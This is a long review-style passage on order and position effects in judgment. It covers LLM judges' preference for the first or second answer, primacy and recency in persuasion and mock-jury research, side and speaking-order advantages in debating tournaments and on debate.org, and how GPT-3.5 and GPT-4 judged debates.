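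Some judges favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* estimated position preference for three judges comparing summaries, where a negative value means a preference for the second text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral at −0.11, GPT-4o-mini had a moderate preference for the second text at −0.57, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a very strong one at −2.35. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever text came second in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on only one.

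GPT-4o-mini's position preference depended on the task. It favoured the second text in *BayesJudge*, but in Yagubyan's experiment it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The newer GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of the 29, which is within the range of chance. Yet when the questions were tested individually, each judge showed a significant position effect on 24 of them.

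Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave highly repeatable verdicts but still favored one position. Their test-retest reliabilities were 0.992 and 0.988. Their position biases were 0.192 and 0.125, so one position received about 69% of Qwen's verdicts and 62.5% of Gemini's.

Some newer judges show small effects. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, one test compared plain texts with versions that had citations. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, changing the order of the two changed the cited text's win rate by only 2.7 percentage points. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that GPT-5.5 is insensitive to order in general. The neutral result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash also comes from only one kind of material, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet was neutral on one test set but biased on another. The 2026 results therefore don't support a general claim that position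 bias has shrunk or reversed, and anyone who uses a model to judge debates has to test it on those debates.

Ignoring position bias can also make a judge look worse than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) estimated how strongly the verdicts of 20 judges responded to differences in quality. Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th when the calculation left out position and 15th when it included position. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) recommends publishing the verdicts that change with answer order, because the judge can't settle these comparisons and an average would hide them.

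### Human judges

Much less is known about how answer position affects people who judge AI debates. Khan and colleagues randomised the position of the answers for their human judges and compared the results with those of the models. The paper's caption for the relevant chart describes human position bias as minimal in contrast to that of the models, but the main text describes it as similar to GPT-4-Turbo's. According to both, the bias was larger when people saw only the question and the two answers, as one would expect if position matters most to people who have little other information.

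The human sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The test phase produced 953 judgments under four protocols, or about 240 each. If the judgments under one debate protocol were split evenly between the two orders, and accuracy was about 88%, the difference in accuracy between the orders would have a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points. Chance could then produce a difference of up to about 8 points. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the judgments covered only 47 questions.

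The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues had 369 human judges, but it can't isolate the effect of answer position either. The debater for Side A always spoke first, so any preference for the label couldn't be distinguished from an effect of speaking order. Separating them would require showing judges the same transcript and changing only the order in which the final question lists the two answers.

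## First and last in persuasion research

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether the first or the last argument has more influence on an audience. In a typical experiment, people read or hear two messages arguing opposite sides of a question, and half get them in reverse order. The wording stays fixed and neither message replies to the other, so these studies measure the effect of order separately from the advantage of replying to an opponent.

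### From a law to a list of conditions

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund gave college students a document supporting one side of a controversial question, then one supporting the other. The first document influenced the students more, whichever side it took. Lund called this the law of primacy in persuasion, and most researchers accepted it for the next 25 years. In 1950 Harvey Cromwell compared the first and second of a series of argumentative speeches and found that the second had more influence, a recency effect.

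Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale University examined the contradiction in a 1957 volume, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. Many studies of the period found primacy, others found recency and some found neither, according to Smith's encyclopaedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*. Even when Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated Lund's kind of experiment, they did not consistently find primacy, which cast doubt on the law.

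The clearest primacy effect in the volume came from a different task, in which people read two paragraphs Abraham Luchins had written about a boy named Jim, one showing him as outgoing and the other as withdrawn. Jim seemed friendly to 78% of readers when the outgoing paragraph came first and to 18% when it came second. Warning readers against snap judgments, or giving them an unrelated task between the paragraphs, weakened the effect and sometimes reversed it.

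Readers assume that both paragraphs about Jim describe the same boy, so they can explain the second in light of the first (an outgoing boy who happened to be tired that afternoon). Two debaters who contradict each other don't give judges the same reason to reconcile what they say. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, a textbook chapter, similarly distinguishes judgments of people, where primacy is much stronger, from presentations, where some evidence points to strong recency.

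In another Yale experiment, on commitment, Hovland and two colleagues had pupils read one side of an issue, then asked some of them to write down their opinion for publication under their own names. Those pupils changed their minds less than the rest when they read the other side. Primacy could therefore come from what people do between the messages as well as from the messages themselves.

By the mid-1960s researchers had found so many influences on the order effect that they stopped looking for a single law. Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966) instead proposed ranking variables in a hierarchy by how strongly they push an audience toward primacy or recency. The direction is still disputed. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, a mathematical study of how opinions change, says the existence of order effects is largely established but calls their direction "a more convoluted matter".

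### Forgetting and the timing of the verdict

In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell offered an explanation that could account for both effects. They edited the court transcript of a suit for damages over a defective vaporizer, putting all the material for the plaintiff in one block and all the material for the defendant in another. Some participants got the plaintiff's block first and others got the defendant's first. Miller and Campbell also varied the time between the blocks and the time between the second block and the verdict, making each either negligible or a week.

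Their argument rests on the shape of the forgetting curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. As an invented example, suppose a message keeps 30% of its force after a week and 25% after two weeks. If the second message comes a week after the first and the verdict follows at once, the first message is at 30% and the second at 100%, which should produce a strong recency effect. If the verdict comes a week later instead, the messages are at 25% and 30%, and most of the difference is gone.

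Forgetting alone cannot produce primacy, because the first message is always older. The theory needs a second assumption, which in Smith's account is that the first message interferes with how people take in the second. The table represents this interference as a fixed 10-point bonus for the first message.

| | Verdict at once | Verdict a week later |
|---|---|---|
| **No delay between messages** | First 90 + 10, second 100. Predicted: no effect. Found: no effect | First 30 + 10, second 30. Predicted: primacy. Found: primacy |
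| **A week between messages** | First 30 + 10, second 100. Predicted: strong recency. Found: recency | First 25 + 10, second 30. Predicted: little effect. Found: no effect |

The data fit the pattern in all four cells, although a prediction of "no effect" is easy to satisfy in a small experiment. The size of the bonus is also a free choice, and with a bonus of 20 points we would expect primacy in the upper left cell by the same reasoning, but Miller and Campbell found none there.

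The evidence supports the pattern better than it supports the proposed mechanism. If people are persuaded by what they still remember, those who remember more of a message should be more persuaded by it, yet Smith reports that memory was not a strong predictor of persuasion. *Affect and Memory*, a study of how people form impressions from lists of traits, describes a sharper conflict in several earlier experiments. The first traits influenced people's impression of a person most, but people recalled the last traits best. They had apparently formed an opinion as they went along and kept it after forgetting some of the reasons.

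Memory research gives some independent support to the upper right cell. Bjork (2001), in *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory*, argues that as time passes after a series of events, the newest memories lose their advantage and the oldest become easier to recall. He finds this shift on many time scales and in several species. This shift would produce primacy after a week's delay even if the messages didn't interfere with each other, but only if people's verdicts depend on what they can recall at the time.

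### Updating after each message or at the end

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) depends on when people revise their opinion, and forgetting plays no part in it. They begin with a current belief, the anchor, and adjust it in response to new evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, state the updating rule in a general form, which in Hogarth and Einhorn's notation is

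S<sub>k</sub> = S<sub>k−1</sub> + w<sub>k</sub> [s(x<sub>k</sub>) − R]

S<sub>k−1</sub> is the belief before message k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S<sub>k</sub> is the belief after it. The strength of the message, s(x<sub>k</sub>), runs from −1 (decisive against the claim) to +1 (decisive for it). R, the reference point that separates favourable from unfavourable evidence, is 0 in the simplest version. The weight w<sub>k</sub> depends on how far the belief can still move. It is 1 − S<sub>k−1</sub> for favourable evidence and S<sub>k−1</sub> for unfavourable evidence, leaving out two constants for a person's sensitivity to each kind.

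Order matters because the weight people give a piece of information depends on what they already believe. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe a contrast effect in which the more firmly people hold a belief, the more a piece of negative information lowers it and the less a piece of positive information raises it.

Take a judge in the waterworks case who begins with a belief of 0.5 that a power cut stopped the pump. One message supports the power cut with a strength of 0.6, and another opposes it with a strength of −0.6. A judge who updates step by step gets these results:

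| Order | After the first message | After the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Support, then opposition | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Opposition, then support | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The messages are equally strong, but the judge ends up on the side of whichever came last. The judge's final belief differs by 0.36 between the two orders. This gap always equals the product of the two strengths (0.6 × 0.6), whatever the judge believed at the start, so the recency effect is very small for two weak messages and becomes large as they get stronger.

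Suppose instead that the judge waits until the end, combines the messages and adjusts once. If both count equally, they cancel out and the belief stays at 0.5 in either order. If the judge's attention fades, so that the first message gets 60% of the weight and the second 40%, the combined strength is 0.12 in favour of whichever side came first. The judge's belief in the power cut is then 0.56 when the supporting message comes first and 0.44 when it comes second. This is a primacy effect of 12 points, whereas the same messages produced a recency effect of 36 points when the judge updated after each one.

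People asked for a single verdict at the end may still update their views along the way. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people would wait and combine the items at the end if they were simple, but would update step by step if the material was long or complicated, because holding all of it in mind is too demanding. They also expected later items in a very long series to have less influence as people tire or become settled in their view. The model can therefore account for almost any result unless the experimenter specifies the task in advance.

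*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported the recency prediction. It found significant recency when pieces of evidence pointed in different directions, and the effect was larger when the pieces differed more in value, as the product rule implies. The effect was still significant after participants received training intended partly to help them understand the task.

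This kind of recency breaks Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising probabilities and the usual standard of rational belief. Under that rule, the same independent evidence leads to the same conclusion in any order. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows how recency arises when people give too little weight to what they already believed, so that each new piece of evidence shrinks the contribution of everything before it. In the study's task, people saw beads drawn from a hidden box and had to work out which box it was. The paper's model predicts more confidence in the right box when the informative beads come late.

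Hogarth and Einhorn's formula describes such behaviour, but the description is doubtful at the extremes. With the weights used here, a message of strength −1 reduces any belief to zero, however good the earlier evidence was, and a later message of strength +1 raises it to 1.

### Motivation, familiarity and expectations

Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener (1994) gave people two opposing messages and varied how much the issue would affect them personally. People with something at stake were influenced more by the first message (primacy), and the others were influenced more by the second (recency). The researchers attributed this to elaboration, the amount of thought people give to a message. Someone who thinks hard about the first message forms an opinion strong enough to resist the second, but an opinion formed with little thought is weak enough for the second message to overturn.

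Smith also reports work by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on how people form impressions. In that work, primacy and recency effects both tended to shrink when people felt responsible for a decision or thought the outcome was important. So a motivated judge might show primacy or no order effect.

Richard Petty and colleagues (2001) proposed that whether more thought leads to primacy or recency depends on how the arguments are grouped. When all the arguments for one side came before all those for the other, people who thought more showed more primacy. When the arguments weren't grouped by side, people who thought more showed more recency. This makes sense if careful readers form a firm opinion at a natural break. Haugtvedt and Wegener's materials had such a break between the two messages, but a transcript in which the sides keep alternating may not.

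Familiarity also seems to matter. Robert Lana found in 1961 that people who already knew a topic well tended toward primacy, while those who knew little tended toward recency. Judges in AI debates usually know little about the disputed facts, so they would probably tend toward recency if Lana's result carries over. However, prior knowledge of a public controversy differs from having read the story or log that a debate is about.

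Igou and Bless (2003), in *Inferring the importance of arguments*, focused on the audience's assumptions about the speaker rather than its mental effort. People expect speakers to follow conversational conventions about where to put their best points. In three studies, arguments had the most influence where participants expected the most important ones to appear. The effect disappeared when the experimenters gave participants reason to think those expectations did not apply. Fatigue and forgetting do not easily explain this result, since neither would go away when the audience changed its view of the speaker's habits.

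Such expectations can make a weak argument hurt the side that presents it. Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game in which two contestants could see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that the judge could not see. One contestant wanted the judge to think the sticks' average length was above five inches, the other that it was below, and each could reveal one stick. The researchers first asked 723 people which stick a contestant would show, then had them act as the judge.

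About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When the first contestant showed these people a stick only one inch on the favourable side of the midpoint, their belief moved away from that contestant's claim, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. They presumably reasoned that a contestant with a better stick would have shown it. Among people without that expectation, the average was 50.1. Barnett and colleagues used only the judgment after the first stick so that order effects would not interfere, but the result implies that opening with a minor point can hurt a debater if the judge expects the best evidence first.

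An early message can also change how people interpret a later one. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* (Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with moderately strong arguments for a traffic construction project. People found the arguments more convincing when they were told beforehand that a majority, rather than a minority, supported them. The same information had no such effect when it came after the arguments.

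Linne and colleagues call this assimilation, since people interpret the new information to fit what they have already concluded. The researchers expect assimilation when the later information is ambiguous, and contrast when it flatly contradicts the earlier conclusion. Contrast makes the later message seem more opposed to the first than it would have on its own. Both could happen in a debate. A judge who has accepted Alice's account may read an ambiguous log entry in her favour, but could hardly do the same with page 12, which records that the pump has its own diesel engine.

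### Mock juries

Trials resemble debate more closely than most persuasion experiments do, because an audience hears two sides and has to choose. Speaking order also raises a question of fairness, since the prosecution speaks both first and last in many American criminal trials. In 1968, the legal scholar Lawson argued that primacy effects influence jurors and worried that they could distort deliberation, according to Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion*. Lawson also cited a study in which warning people about first impressions reduced the effect.

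Newer experiments with mock jurors have mostly found the reverse. Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020), whose experiment the Stetson article summarises, gave participants 12 pieces of information about an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. Few people knew the access code, and a confident eyewitness placed him at the scene. But someone had seen him shortly afterwards in a place he could hardly have reached in time.

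One version of the case put the incriminating information first and the exculpatory information last, and the other mixed the two in a balanced order. With the incriminating information first, 32% of participants convicted, compared with 40% in the balanced version. Strong early leanings toward guilt had not lasted. The 8-point difference doesn't measure the effect of a full reversal, because the comparison was with a mixed order. A version with the exculpatory information first might have produced a larger gap.

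The experimenters had expected early evidence to have more influence than later evidence, because people tend to fit facts into a coherent story. Jurors who settled early on a story of guilt, for example, should have explained away later evidence. To strengthen this tendency, the experimenters asked some participants halfway through which way they were leaning, but this did not produce the predicted primacy effect.

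*The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) had participants read about a homicide trial with two strong items of evidence and two weak ones, in varying order. They returned more guilty verdicts when the last item was strong. In the first two experiments, the strong items were fingerprints and a video confession, and the weak ones were DNA and eyewitness testimony. This recency effect appeared again in a further experiment where the DNA evidence was strong and the fingerprint evidence weak, so it did not depend on jurors finding fingerprints especially convincing. The last experiment used a different trial with six items, partly to look for a primacy effect, and found only a recency effect.

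These results support ending on a strong point more directly than they support speaking last. The 2021 experiments varied the position of the strong evidence, whereas a debate experiment on order would vary which side's text comes last. Speaking last may not help a debater much if the final text is weak.

### A question between the messages

Liekefett and Becker (2026), in *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, tested whether a question asked between two opposing messages can create an order effect. The participants believed in homeopathy. One message described individual studies that found it effective, and the other gave the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. After each message, participants rated how trustworthy they found the science on homeopathy.

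In the first experiment, with 286 participants, the share who no longer believed in homeopathy was 16 percentage points higher when the consensus came last than when it came first. The difference was 15 points in the second experiment, with 322 participants, and 18 points in the third, with 516 participants across five conditions. The third was a preregistered replication, meaning the researchers had fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance.

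The third experiment also left out the trust ratings for some participants. Among them, the order effect disappeared, with a non-significant difference of 3 points in the other direction. The contrast between the conditions with and without ratings was significant (p = 0.012) but exploratory.

Liekefett and Becker favour an explanation based on consistency. People who have just read that some studies support homeopathy will say they trust the science, which makes it awkward to dismiss the same science when it contradicts them a minute later. Liekefett and Becker acknowledge that Hogarth and Einhorn's model can also explain the result, because asking for a rating between the messages encourages people to update step by step. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, since removing the rating removed both the commitment and the pause.

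Interim questions had different effects in these studies. Signing an opinion for publication made the Yale pupils resist the second message, while rating the science made homeopathy supporters more open to it. Stating a leaning did not give the mock jurors the primacy that the experimenters expected. The effect appears to depend on what people commit themselves to. The pupils had publicly taken a side, while the homeopathy supporters had endorsed a source that was about to contradict their view.

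Asking for the judge's opinion during an AI debate, as Irving and colleagues suggested, may therefore change the final verdict. An experimenter who wants to know how judges behave without interruptions needs a second group of judges who give only a final verdict.

### Alternating arguments and an immediate verdict

Miller and Campbell would predict no order effect for a judge who reads a whole debate in one sitting and decides at once (the upper left cell of their table). This prediction is more likely to hold when the sides alternate. If each side has three texts, the judge reads the first side's texts earlier than the second side's by an average of one text's reading time. If each side's texts came in a block, the gap would be three times as long. A judge who can scroll back through the transcript depends even less on memory, and a language model that has the whole transcript as its input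 has no week-long delay in which to forget it.

The belief-adjustment model predicts a mild recency effect if the judge updates after every text. Suppose each text has a strength of 0.2, the judge starts at 0.5, and each side has three texts. The judge's belief in the side that speaks last ends at 0.54 if the sides alternate and at 0.62 if each side presents its texts in one block. Reversing the order shifts the final belief by 8 points in the alternating debate and by 24 points in the blocked one. Alternating removes about two thirds of the effect because each side replies before the other can build up a large lead.

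Like any side preference, a shift of this size matters mainly in close debates. The arguments in this example are exactly balanced, so a judge who must pick a winner would choose the last speaker every time, even with a belief of only 0.54.

The theories of motivation give weaker support to the same conclusion. Haugtvedt and Wegener's result would lead us to expect a careful judge to favour the earlier arguments, but Petty and colleagues' work suggests that this primacy effect depends on a clear separation between the sides, which alternating texts don't provide. Careful reading should then favour the later arguments, if it favours either.

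If Igou and Bless are right, the rules of a debate may influence order effects as much as the judge's habits do. A judge who knows that debaters may not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals has reason to look for the best points in the openings and give the openings more weight. A judge who expects a closing statement to gather the strongest points would give the closing more weight. Two experiments with identical texts could therefore produce opposite order effects because their instructions to the judge differed.

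A judge may also stop reading before the end of the debate. Linne and colleagues treat the final judgment as whatever a person believes when they stop processing, and people with little motivation stop early. The closing text has no influence on a judge who stops before reaching it. Recency would then be weakest among the least attentive readers, the opposite of what Haugtvedt and Wegener found with two short messages.

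## Side and speaking position in debating competitions

Speakers in debating competitions reply to each other, unlike the messages in the previous section's persuasion experiments. Competitions also provide conditions that are hard to arrange in a laboratory: the speakers have often practised for years, every speech has a set length, the organisers usually assign the sides, and trained judges have to name a winner. One large tournament can produce hundreds of results.

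However, nobody can mark a verdict on a typical motion (the claim under debate) right or wrong. One example, from the Oxford Schools guide to debating, is "This House would lower the voting age to 16". Tournament records therefore show how often each side won, but not how accurate the judges were. A swap test is also impossible once a debate is over, so a win rate reflects both the judge's side preference and the quality of the speeches.

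### Two formats

The World Universities Debating Championships use the British Parliamentary format, which has four teams of two people. The two government teams support the motion, and the two opposition teams oppose it. Organisers assign the positions at random. The table shows the order of the eight speeches and, assuming seven-minute speeches, how long before the end of the debate each team finishes.

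| Team | Speeches | Minutes from its last speech to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Opening government | 1 and 3 | 35 |
| Opening opposition | 2 and 4 | 28 |
| Closing government | 5 and 7 | 7 |
| Closing opposition | 6 and 8 | 0 |

Judges rank all four teams, so each team also competes with the other team on its own side. First place earns three points and last place earns none. If position made no difference, the teams in each position would earn a quarter of the points over many debates.

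Debaters' tasks depend on their position. The opening government defines the motion and builds a case for it. The opening opposition has to accept that definition, refute the case and add arguments of its own (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele 2022, online appendix to *Self-Persuasion*).

Canadian parliamentary debate has only two teams, the government and the opposition. The government speaks for seven minutes, the opposition for seven, the government for seven, the opposition for ten, and the government for three. Both sides get 17 minutes, but the government speaks first and last. The format is a useful comparison with British Parliamentary debate, where the opposition always speaks last, so its wins could come from opposing the motion or from speaking last.

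### A Canadian tournament

Paul-Erik Veel's *Determinants of Debating Success* (2009), in the Monash Debating Review, analysed 188 debates from a 2006 tournament at McGill University. The government won 82 of them, or 43.6%. If each debate were decided by a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur slightly less than one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence of an opposition advantage. The government had the last word in these debates, but that was not enough to give it a winning record.

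Canadian debaters thought the government had difficulties because judges demand more from the side that proposes something and because three minutes are too few to answer a ten-minute speech. Since 2003 the government had been allowed to move one minute from its opening speech to its closing speech, making them six and four minutes long. About two thirds of the governments at McGill did so.

Veel used a probit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a government win. He measured the teams' relative strength by their speakers' marks in other debates at the tournament. He also included the round of the tournament, the reputation of each team's university, the extended closing speech and the opposition's option to split its ten-minute speech in two. With these factors in the model, he found no significant difference between the sides and concluded that the government's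 disadvantage disappears.

The regression doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Veel tested the model's constant, which describes only the third of governments that did not extend their closing speech. His model with just the significant variables implies that a government facing an equally strong team wins 56% of the time without the extension and 38% with it. The average across all governments is about 44%, almost exactly the raw figure. A model that controls only for team strength also gives 44%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 52%. The controls therefore barely changed the gap, and the sample is too small to show whether it is real. A study would need about 480 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

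Governments that used the longer closing speech were 21 percentage points less likely to win in the full probit model and 13 points less likely in a simpler linear model, although debaters expected it to help. If judges gave much more weight to what they heard last, the extra minute at the end should have helped. But Veel points out that teams may choose the longer closing speech when they have a weak case and little to say at the start. Against this, he cites anecdotal evidence that many teams always use it or never do. Splitting the opposition's speech made no detectable difference.

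A university's reputation mattered more than either timing option. A team from a well-known university had an advantage of about 27 points over one from elsewhere, even after controlling for speaker marks. The effect was clear only among the stronger government teams. Veel suggests that judges may give a famous university the benefit of the doubt in close debates, though he accepts that reputation could also reflect skill his strength measure missed.

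### Experienced and lay judges

Barnes (2014), in *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges*, tested whether lay judges favour the same positions as expert judges. He used an invitational British Parliamentary tournament with 16 strong teams, 16 highly regarded judges and 20 preliminary debates. He recruited 40 staff, faculty and students with no experience of competitive speaking and gave them a half-hour briefing. They watched the same debates as the experts, in separate panels of three, and each judge wrote down a ranking before the panel's discussion.

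Both kinds of panel tended to favour the closing opposition and rank the opening government low, and the lay panels did so more strongly. Barnes plotted each position's share of the points and found the same zigzag pattern in seven earlier years of the tournament and at the 2014 world championships in Chennai.

The earlier years are important because 20 debates is a small sample. In a single tournament of that size, a position with no advantage could get from about 17% to 33% of the points by chance. The lay panels could not correct for this because they watched the same teams as the experts.

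Recency alone can't explain the zigzag, because the closing government earned fewer points than the opening opposition even though its last speech came 21 minutes later. However, the opposition speaks after the government in both halves of the debate, so these results can't separate the benefit of opposing the motion from the benefit of replying.

Barnes concludes that the pattern doesn't come from habits within the debating community, because lay judges showed it even more strongly. This is convincing about the judges' habits, but the speakers were experienced debaters and may give better speeches when they go last. Better speeches could not explain why lay judges favoured the closing opposition more than the experts did, because both groups heard the same words. If that difference is more than chance, it must come from the judges. Memory may be a reason, since the lay judges were allowed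 to take notes but did not have to.

Even the experts often disagreed. Barnes compared rankings by counting how many of the six possible pairs of teams two judges put in a different order. Before discussion, two experts on the same panel disagreed on an average of 2.0 pairs and two lay judges on 2.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two random rankings would differ on three pairs on average. The three experts did not all start with the same ranking in any of the 20 debates. If the lay panels had decided the tournament, two of the four finalists would have been different. With this much disagreement, many of the rankings must have been close calls, which even a mild preference for one position can decide.

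The world championships' manual, WUDC (2023), covers how panels deliberate and some pitfalls for judges to avoid. Comparing the opening government with the closing opposition probably puts the most strain on a judge's memory, because their last speeches are 35 minutes apart. Barnes found the clearest trends for these same two teams.

### What could cause an imbalance

A motion may be easier to argue from one side. Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2015), from the Australasian university championships, counted each side's wins on each motion. The affirmative won 8 debates and lost 14 on whether people in very corrupt states should evade tax, and won 7 and lost 3 on abolishing time limits for prosecuting crimes. The tournament labelled both motions imbalanced, but its threshold for that label was low, since 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8 about 29% of the time.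 Across four of the motions, the affirmative won 30 debates and the negative 31, and the splits on individual motions were about as uneven as chance would produce.

The tournament also recorded how often each side vetoed a motion. Teams cast their vetoes before anyone has spoken, so the counts show which side debaters expected to be harder, unaffected by the judge of that debate. Affirmative teams vetoed the tax motion eight times and negative teams three times, which fits the result. But affirmative teams also vetoed the motion on time limits slightly more often than negative teams did, 15 times to 12, and they won most of the debates on it.

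The judges' politics may also matter. *The "Dirty Slate"* (2005), a thesis at Texas Tech University, reported signs of political bias in tournament results and survey answers. If motions tend to put the politically favoured position on the same side, political bias will look like a side advantage.

The burden of proof could also favour the opposition. A judge who finds the arguments equally strong may decide that the government has failed to prove its case. This would give the opposition most of the closest debates, even if the judge had no preference for opposing teams. Veel's result is consistent with this explanation. In the Canadian format the government proposes the topic itself, so unfair motions are unlikely to explain its losing record.

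Later speakers can also respond to more of the debate. Coaches in Public Forum, an American format with two teams, commonly believe that the team speaking second has the advantage because it hears the opponent's final speech before choosing what to emphasise in its own. Rostrum's *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (2012) calls this belief "only about half true". It accepts that hindsight helps but argues that speaking first has benefits too. The article is a coach's opinion and gives no win rates. In British Parliamentary debate, speaking late has a disadvantage because the opening team on the same side may already have used the best arguments.

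Finally, judges may remember the later speeches better or give them more weight, as the theories of recency in the previous section suggest.

### Separating the explanations

Each explanation calls for a different comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The motion favours one side | Many debates on each of several motions, with sides drawn at random |
| One side carries the burden of proof | The same issue worded in opposite ways, so that each position in turn has to be proved |
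| Later speakers can reply to more | Simultaneous and sequential debates on the same motion, printed in the same order for the judge |
| Judges remember later speeches better | The same debate judged from memory by some people and with a full transcript by others |

Public Forum partly separates side from speaking order. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *Competition Events Guide* (2017), the winner of a coin flip chooses either the side or the speaking order, and the other team makes the remaining choice. Con may therefore speak first, and a large set of results should contain every combination of side and order. But because the teams choose their combination, a good result for Con speaking second might only mean that strong teams prefer that position. Assigning both side and order at random would remove this problem.

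Even when a debate format fixes the speaking order, its results can help show whether one side's advantage comes from the motions. According to UNLV, Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer assembled a large dataset of American college Lincoln-Douglas debates, which are one-on-one, and used it to test for side bias over twelve years, both overall and on particular topics. If the affirmative wins more often on nearly every topic, one-sided motions are an unlikely cause. The test can't show whether any advantage comes from being affirmative or from the affirmative's place in the speaking order.

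Analysts also need to account for the strength of the teams. In the *Monash Debating Review* (2014), Kumar, Goekjian and Coates proposed rating debaters with chess's Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. They treated a four-team debate as six contests between pairs of teams. With enough results, an analyst could check whether teams in closing opposition do better than their ratings predict. The government's deficit at McGill corresponds to about 45 Elo points, which is small compared with the gaps of several hundred points in the proposal's example debate.

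### Audience votes on debate.org

On debate.org, members debated in writing and other members voted for a winner. These debates resemble AI debates more than tournament speeches do, because the judges read a transcript and could reread earlier texts. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) started with 77,655 debates from the site and kept those with three to five rounds, no forfeits and a winning margin of more than two votes.

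Con won 63.1% of the three-round debates, 55.1% of the four-round debates and 62.1% of the five-round debates. Con usually posted last, and the researchers think voters probably favoured the last speaker. A rule that ignores what the debaters wrote and always predicts a win for the last speaker was right in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. Two of the researchers read a sample of 75 debates and picked the winners themselves. They agreed with the voters 77% and 79% of the time, only about ten points more often than the rule did.

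The last-speaker rule succeeds partly because Con wins often. Always predicting Con would be right in at most 63.1% of the filtered debates, whatever the mix of debate lengths. If the 67.5% comes from the same data, the last-speaker rule does at least four percentage points better, which is possible only if Pro won more than half of the debates in which it spoke last. For example, if Pro spoke last in 20% of the debates, the figures would fit last speakers winning 69% of the time as Con and 61% as Pro. Speaking last therefore seems to be correlated with winning for both sides.

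This doesn't prove a recency effect. The debates were sequential, so the last speaker may have won by having more chances to reply.

The speaking order wasn't random either. One member usually opened a debate by posting a claim, and another accepted the challenge. People are presumably more likely to accept a challenge when the claim looks weak or the opponent looks beatable. The member who accepted would also tend to speak last, so last speakers would tend to win even if the order in which voters read the texts had no effect.

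The four-round debates are also hard to explain by recency. Con's share of wins was seven or eight points lower in them than in three- or five-round debates, although the final text is just as recent to a reader in each case. The topics or the members may have differed between debates of different lengths, or Con may have spoken last less often in the four-round ones. The results could also understate any preference for the last speaker, because the voting filter removed debates decided by one or two votes, where such a preference would probably have changed the most results.

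Liu, Liu and He also drew a balanced sample, in which Pro and Con opened equally often and the opening side won exactly half the time. Always picking the last speaker as the winner should therefore match the audience's verdict only half the time. They used the sample to test whether language models would favour the last speaker anyway.

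## Speaking order in AI debates

Three experiments have measured how speaking order affects verdicts when language models judge a debate or write one. The last speaker did better in two of them, and the first speaker did better in the third. None swapped the speaking order while keeping the speakers' words the same, so each result could come from the judge, the speeches or some other difference between the debates.

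### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on debate.org

Liu, Liu and He asked the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the winner in each of the 1,300 debate.org transcripts in their balanced sample, without giving an explanation.

After the transcript, the prompt listed the two sides' labels, and the model had to reply with one of them. The researchers could therefore change the labels or their order without changing the transcript. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured the side listed second. When the researchers always listed Con second instead of randomising the order, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in Con's favour in 86 debates and in Pro's favour in 25. For GPT-4, the numbers were 54 and 6.

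The labels had a larger effect on GPT-3.5. Moving the label B from Con to Pro shifted 178 verdicts towards Pro and 59 towards Con. When the labels were 1 and −1, moving −1 from Con to Pro shifted 556 verdicts towards Pro and 33 towards Con.

To test speaking order, the researchers always listed Pro first and always gave Con the second label of the pair. Any preference for the second place or for the label B therefore helped Con whether Con had spoken first or last. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker.

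| Labels for Pro and Con | Pro spoke last, verdicts for Pro | Con spoke last, verdicts for Con | All verdicts for the last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 389 of 642 (61%) | 427 of 642 (67%) | 816 of 1,284 (64%) |
| P and C | 408 of 653 (62%) | 460 of 644 (71%) | 868 of 1,297 (67%) |
| 1 and −1 | 238 of 647 (37%) | 575 of 645 (89%) | 813 of 1,292 (63%) |
| Pro and Con | 399 of 617 (65%) | 426 of 674 (63%) | 825 of 1,291 (64%) |

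(Two of the published totals, 653 and 674, can't be right, because each side spoke last in only 650 debates. The error is too small to change the percentages much.)

Speaking last helped Pro about as much with the labels 1 and −1 as with A and B. With 1 and −1, Pro won 37% of debates when it spoke last and 11% when Con did, a difference of 26 percentage points, compared with 27 under A and B. Pro's 37% doesn't show that GPT-3.5 disliked last speakers, because Con had the label −1, which the model strongly favoured.

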